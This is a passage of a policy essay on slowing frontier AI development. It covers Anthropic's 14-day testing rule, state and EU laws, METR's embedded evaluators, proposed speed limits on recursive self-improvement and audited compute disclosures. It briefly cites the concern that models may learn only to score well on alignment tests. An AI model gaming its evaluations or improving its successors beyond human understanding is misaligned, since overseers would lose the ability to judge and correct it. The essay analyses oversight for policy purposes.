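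Amodei calls Anthropic's voluntary measures first steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time". The company also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The 14-day rule is not currently part of the Responsible Scaling Policy. When Anthropic (2026) updated the policy's web page on 2 December, two days after announcing the rule, the July version was still current. Anthropic needs its board's approval to change that policy and must publish a record of the change, but it has announced no such requirements for changing the 14-day rule.

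## Laws, outside evaluators and joint limits on pace

Anthropic loses ground during its 14-day wait because its rivals don't have to wait. A rule that bound every developer would remove most of that disadvantage. In the earlier example of two companies choosing between releasing now and testing for another month, a company gains $2 million by releasing early if its rival waits and $3 million if its rival also releases early. If a law fined early releases by more than $3 million, each company would do better by waiting, whatever its rival did. Both would wait, so neither would pay the fine, and each would earn $10 million instead of $7 million.

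The fine has to be larger if regulators miss some breaches. If they catch only one in four, the fine must exceed $12 million. The rule also has to cover every serious rival, because a developer the rule doesn't cover can still release early and take the customers.

A law can also change what a company cuts. If the law guaranteed the two weeks of testing in the 12-week plan, managers would have to handle a training delay by dropping features, shortening tuning or postponing the launch. They could still give the testers too few chips or an outdated model unless the law also ruled that out.

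### What California, New York and the European Union require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers, which matters because most known cuts to safety work became public through insiders.

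New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027 and allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden a company to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before she signed the bill that December, and the final law does not include this ban.

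The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is one of these. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. The code of practice, with its 20-day testing window, is a voluntary way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

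| Law | What it fixes | Who checks | Maximum cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A public framework that the company must follow | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster incident reports | A new state office and New York's attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Testing and reduction of systemic risks | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and possible withdrawal of the model |

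The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic spent about $1 million on computing every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. If a day's delay costs a company more than $1 million in lost sales, California's fine won't make it wait. The embarrassment of a lawsuit might, especially if the company has just sold shares to the public. The European fine is large enough to matter by itself, since a company with $40 billion in revenue could owe $1.2 billion. But the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, so it is too early to know how it will use that power.

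### Following a policy and reaching a safety level

SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework but lets the company decide what to promise in it. A developer whose framework guarantees ten days of testing breaks the law if it releases a model after nine, while a developer whose framework gives no number of days can test for two and still comply. The law may therefore encourage companies to write vague frameworks.

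SB 53 doesn't stop developers from weakening their frameworks. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. For a significant change like this, the law requires only that the company publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

A legal duty to follow a published framework still helps protect against deadline pressure, which mostly leads to cuts late in a project and out of public view. A manager a week from launch can't legally skip a test the framework requires, and staff who object can point to the law instead of their own judgement. A company that wants to change the rule has to do so in public.

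A law that required a certain level of safety would do more, but someone would have to measure that level. According to Cotra, researchers have no settled way to measure whether an increasingly powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but she notes that training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. A legislature that wrote a required score into law would be guessing, and it would give developers an even stronger reason to train for that score.

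Each company that signs the European code sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and promises to go ahead only if its model meets them. It must also send its reasoning to the AI Office, which can object. How well this works depends on whether officials know enough to challenge a company's account of its own model.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that American law require developers to publish regular reports on their overall risk and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, in addition to providing frameworks and reports on individual models. These rules would produce better information about safety work but would not require any particular result.

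### Liability

Liability makes a company pay for harm it causes but leaves the launch decision to the company. Suppose another month of testing would reduce the chance of a $10 billion accident from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, preventing $50 million of expected harm. If the company would have to pay for all of that harm, it should accept a delay that costs $20 million. But victims may be unable to prove which model helped an attacker, or that the developer was careless. If the company expects to pay only a quarter of the damage, the extra testing saves it just $12.5 million, which is less than the delay costs, so it releases the model.

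The gap is widest for the worst disasters, since a company can't pay more than it owns. Liability therefore works better for a wrong drug dose than for an engineered epidemic. Amodei argues, in a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed safety regulations. He wants regulation as well as liability, and Mowshowitz agrees because he thinks liability alone doesn't give companies the right incentives.

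### Evaluators with employee-like access

An outside evaluator who works at the company can see what happens before a launch. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer give a team of evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the models and how the company trains them. He called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down.

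Anthropic committed to this in the same essay. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. The company is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

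Outsiders almost never have evidence about cuts, and evaluators like these could supply it. They could read the original test plan, see that managers shortened it in the seventh week, and ask why. They could also find out whether a safety team had asked for chips and been refused.

Their independence has limits. Under the October terms, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove material in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model designs. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a removal was justified. Yet METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research describes a broader right to remove any non-public information. METR added a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers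 have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

Gyges (2026) answers no to the question in his title, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that those supervisors have legal authority, while METR can stay only as long as Anthropic lets it. METR also had only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. He argues that free use of AI companies' models, which would be expensive to buy, weakens METR's independence. He doubts that METR would pass the independence tests that accountants face, and quotes its disclosure that some staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

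The points about size and legal authority are hard to answer. Six people can't follow everything at a company that size, and they have no power to stop a launch. The evidence on independence is better than Gyges allows. He was writing a month before Anthropic published its terms, and in November METR publicly disagreed with the company about whether its models had crossed a danger threshold. That disagreement didn't stop a launch, however, and a finding that did would be a harder test of independence. In OpenAI's pilot with Apollo Research, the evaluators soon complained of narrower access, which suggests that voluntary arrangements can be fragile.

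### Amodei's five principles for legislation

In his November essay, Amodei proposed making such access compulsory, as one of five principles for a federal law. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, set out the details:

| Principle | What a developer would have to do |
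|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess the risks whenever it starts to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Submit its models to tests by government agencies or licensed organisations, and its security to simulated attacks |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders roughly the access of an employee |
| Speed limit | Wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones |
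| Pacing | Improve safety and security before training or deploying models beyond certain levels of capability |

The assessments, tests and evaluators would provide information, while the speed limit and the pacing rule would hold models back. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block any release, training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk, through a defined process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. States could still set stricter rules in most areas.

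The speed limit targets recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. Companies already do this in modest ways, such as having a model write code that filters training data. Amodei wants to prevent the extreme case, in which each model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding. With a waiting period, no one has to define exactly when ordinary help becomes that dangerous. At its recent pace, Anthropic would have two or three newer models by the time it could use a given model in its research.

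Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and supports the idea. But he estimates that it would buy less time than one might expect:

| Measure | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

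These are medians from a model whose estimates have very wide ranges. In both rows, the first milestone moves by about one waiting period and the second by somewhat less than two, or two at most. The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes the rule covers every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by improving its models in small steps.

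Lifland uses the same method to calculate that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Other research continues during those six weeks, including work that makes the eventual training run more efficient. This is another reason to doubt that the delay greatly reduced Anthropic's lead.

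Under the pacing rule, somebody has to decide when safety has improved enough, and science can't yet support that judgement. Lifland expects endless dispute over such decisions, but he would still rather have the government make them than the companies. Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that companies should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. Deutscher reports that they also said OpenAI had delayed its next flagship model in a similar way. Two close rivals therefore appear to support similar requirements, although each may favor thresholds that suit its own models.

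### Slowing research by moving chips

Dean and Larsen's plan to move chips away from capability research is attractive because a limit on compute avoids the argument over whether a particular model is safe. In their illustration, capability research falls from 66 to 20 per cent of the company's compute, while serving customers rises from about a fifth to 51 per cent. The 66 per cent seems to combine 64 per cent for research with 2 per cent for customer requests whose results the company later uses in training.

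For each research job, the company also logs which other jobs or AI agents the job starts. For each customer request, it logs the account, the model, the amount of text and whether it will train on the result. It also keeps the transcript, unless it has promised the customer not to.

Capability research includes preparing training data and running the AI agents that help with experiments and training. An outside auditor verifies each disclosure, and the company publishes its estimated error and any discrepancy the auditor couldn't resolve.

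Dean and Larsen would first put these disclosures in the framework that SB 53 already requires companies to publish, so that a false figure could break the law. They would then move the disclosures to financial reports or a new regulation with heavier penalties. They expect chief executives and boards to check the figures carefully once they are liable for them.

The size of the resulting slowdown is uncertain. By Greenblatt's formula, a company that cut capability work from 66 to 20 per cent of its compute and kept the same researchers would progress at about 58 per cent of its former speed. The real slowdown would probably be larger, because AI agents now do some of the researchers' work and run on the same chips.

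Growth in computing power would also weaken a limit set as a fixed share of compute. If a company's total compute quadruples every year, 20 per cent of it will equal 66 per cent of the original total after a little over ten months. A regulator would have to keep lowering the share or limit the number of chip-hours instead.

The plan would let companies sell more while they slowed down. They would have less reason to shorten a model's reasoning or limit its users to save chips, so reliability and scope might both benefit. Safety work might not benefit. In the illustration, the share of compute left after capability research and customers rises from about 15 to 29 per cent, but some of that is idle chips and checks on customers, and managers could still refuse a safety team's requests.

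Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a real limit would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They worry most about capability research done on chips missing from the company's records or under another label. Either could happen without a deliberate lie. For example, a team with a borderline project will naturally describe it in whichever way gets it the chips. Executives might also deceive the auditor, or staff might hide work from their own leaders. Where requests have no transcripts, research could also pass for ordinary customer use.

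If the 6 per cent error expected with stronger auditing is a share of all compute, a company that reported using 20 per cent for capability research might be using 26 per cent. That would be 30 per cent more than it declared, but still far less than it used before.

The same logs could help enforce a waiting period, because they record which model each internal job uses. They wouldn't show whether a model was dangerous, so a company under a compute limit would still need safety tests and a rule for acting on the results.

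### Competition law and the American government

Companies that agree on such limits among themselves risk breaking the law. Amodei writes that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact among rivals to delay their products looks very much like one.

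Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. A society of American engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected that argument because it amounted to saying that competition itself was harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down would be making a similar argument. In 1969 the Justice Department settled a case in which it accused carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls. That delay hurt the public, whereas AI companies would claim that theirs helped it, but the case shows that prosecutors may object to agreements about the pace of technology as well as about prices.

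Agreeing on test methods is probably much safer legally for AI developers than agreeing on launch dates. A law that applied to all of them would remove most of the legal risk, since they wouldn't need an agreement with one another. Congress could also exempt certain agreements from the Sherman Act.

The employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July 2026 also looked to the government, but they asked only for a way to slow development if necessary, which is weaker than asking to slow it now. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody has settled what pacing means or how to enforce it. He expects governments to attempt it sooner or later, and fears that they will choose a flawed method if nobody has prepared a better one. A 60-day wait, a limit on compute and a rule about dangerous capabilities would all fit the letter's request, so we can't tell from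 the signatures which of them the staff would support.

The Trump administration has so far preferred a promise from companies to legal requirements. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. It sets no required test, date or share of compute, and because the obligation is only moral, a company that breaks it faces no fine.

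The Accord mentions future laws or regulations only vaguely. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as a success in its own right. The signatories' rivalry limits what the Accord can achieve, because each can honour the vague wording while doing less than the others, who have no legal way to object.

Federal legislation had largely stalled by the end of November, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have joined calls for a bill. But Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses. A federal release gate is therefore possible in 2027 but far from certain.

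### How much time a lead over China can buy

American law can't make Chinese developers slow down along with American ones. Amodei opposes a complete pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, but he thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, even if they cause some delay. He also supports tighter controls on chip exports, which could lengthen the American lead.

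Amodei estimates that American developers' lead over Chinese ones is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If Chinese developers keep their present speed, American ones can delay by at most the length of that lead before they fall behind. They could use it in a single pause or spread it out, for example by working at half speed for one to two years. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. The lead would provide even one extra year only if it reached the top of his estimated range. If Chinese progress depends on copying American models, it might slow too, and the lead would last longer.

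Lifland believes that making the risk very small will take many years, longer than any plausible lead. He does not expect researchers to learn within a year or two how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, even with AI's help. He thinks the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

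An early pause would use up some of the lead before anyone knew whether China would agree. Amodei's approach preserves more of the lead but may leave too little time if alignment is as hard as Lifland thinks. Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long alignment research will take, and nobody has good evidence on that. Both want the two countries to cooperate, and the third step of Amodei's September plan was coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei has since welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would let each government report an accident but not check whether the other had slowed down.
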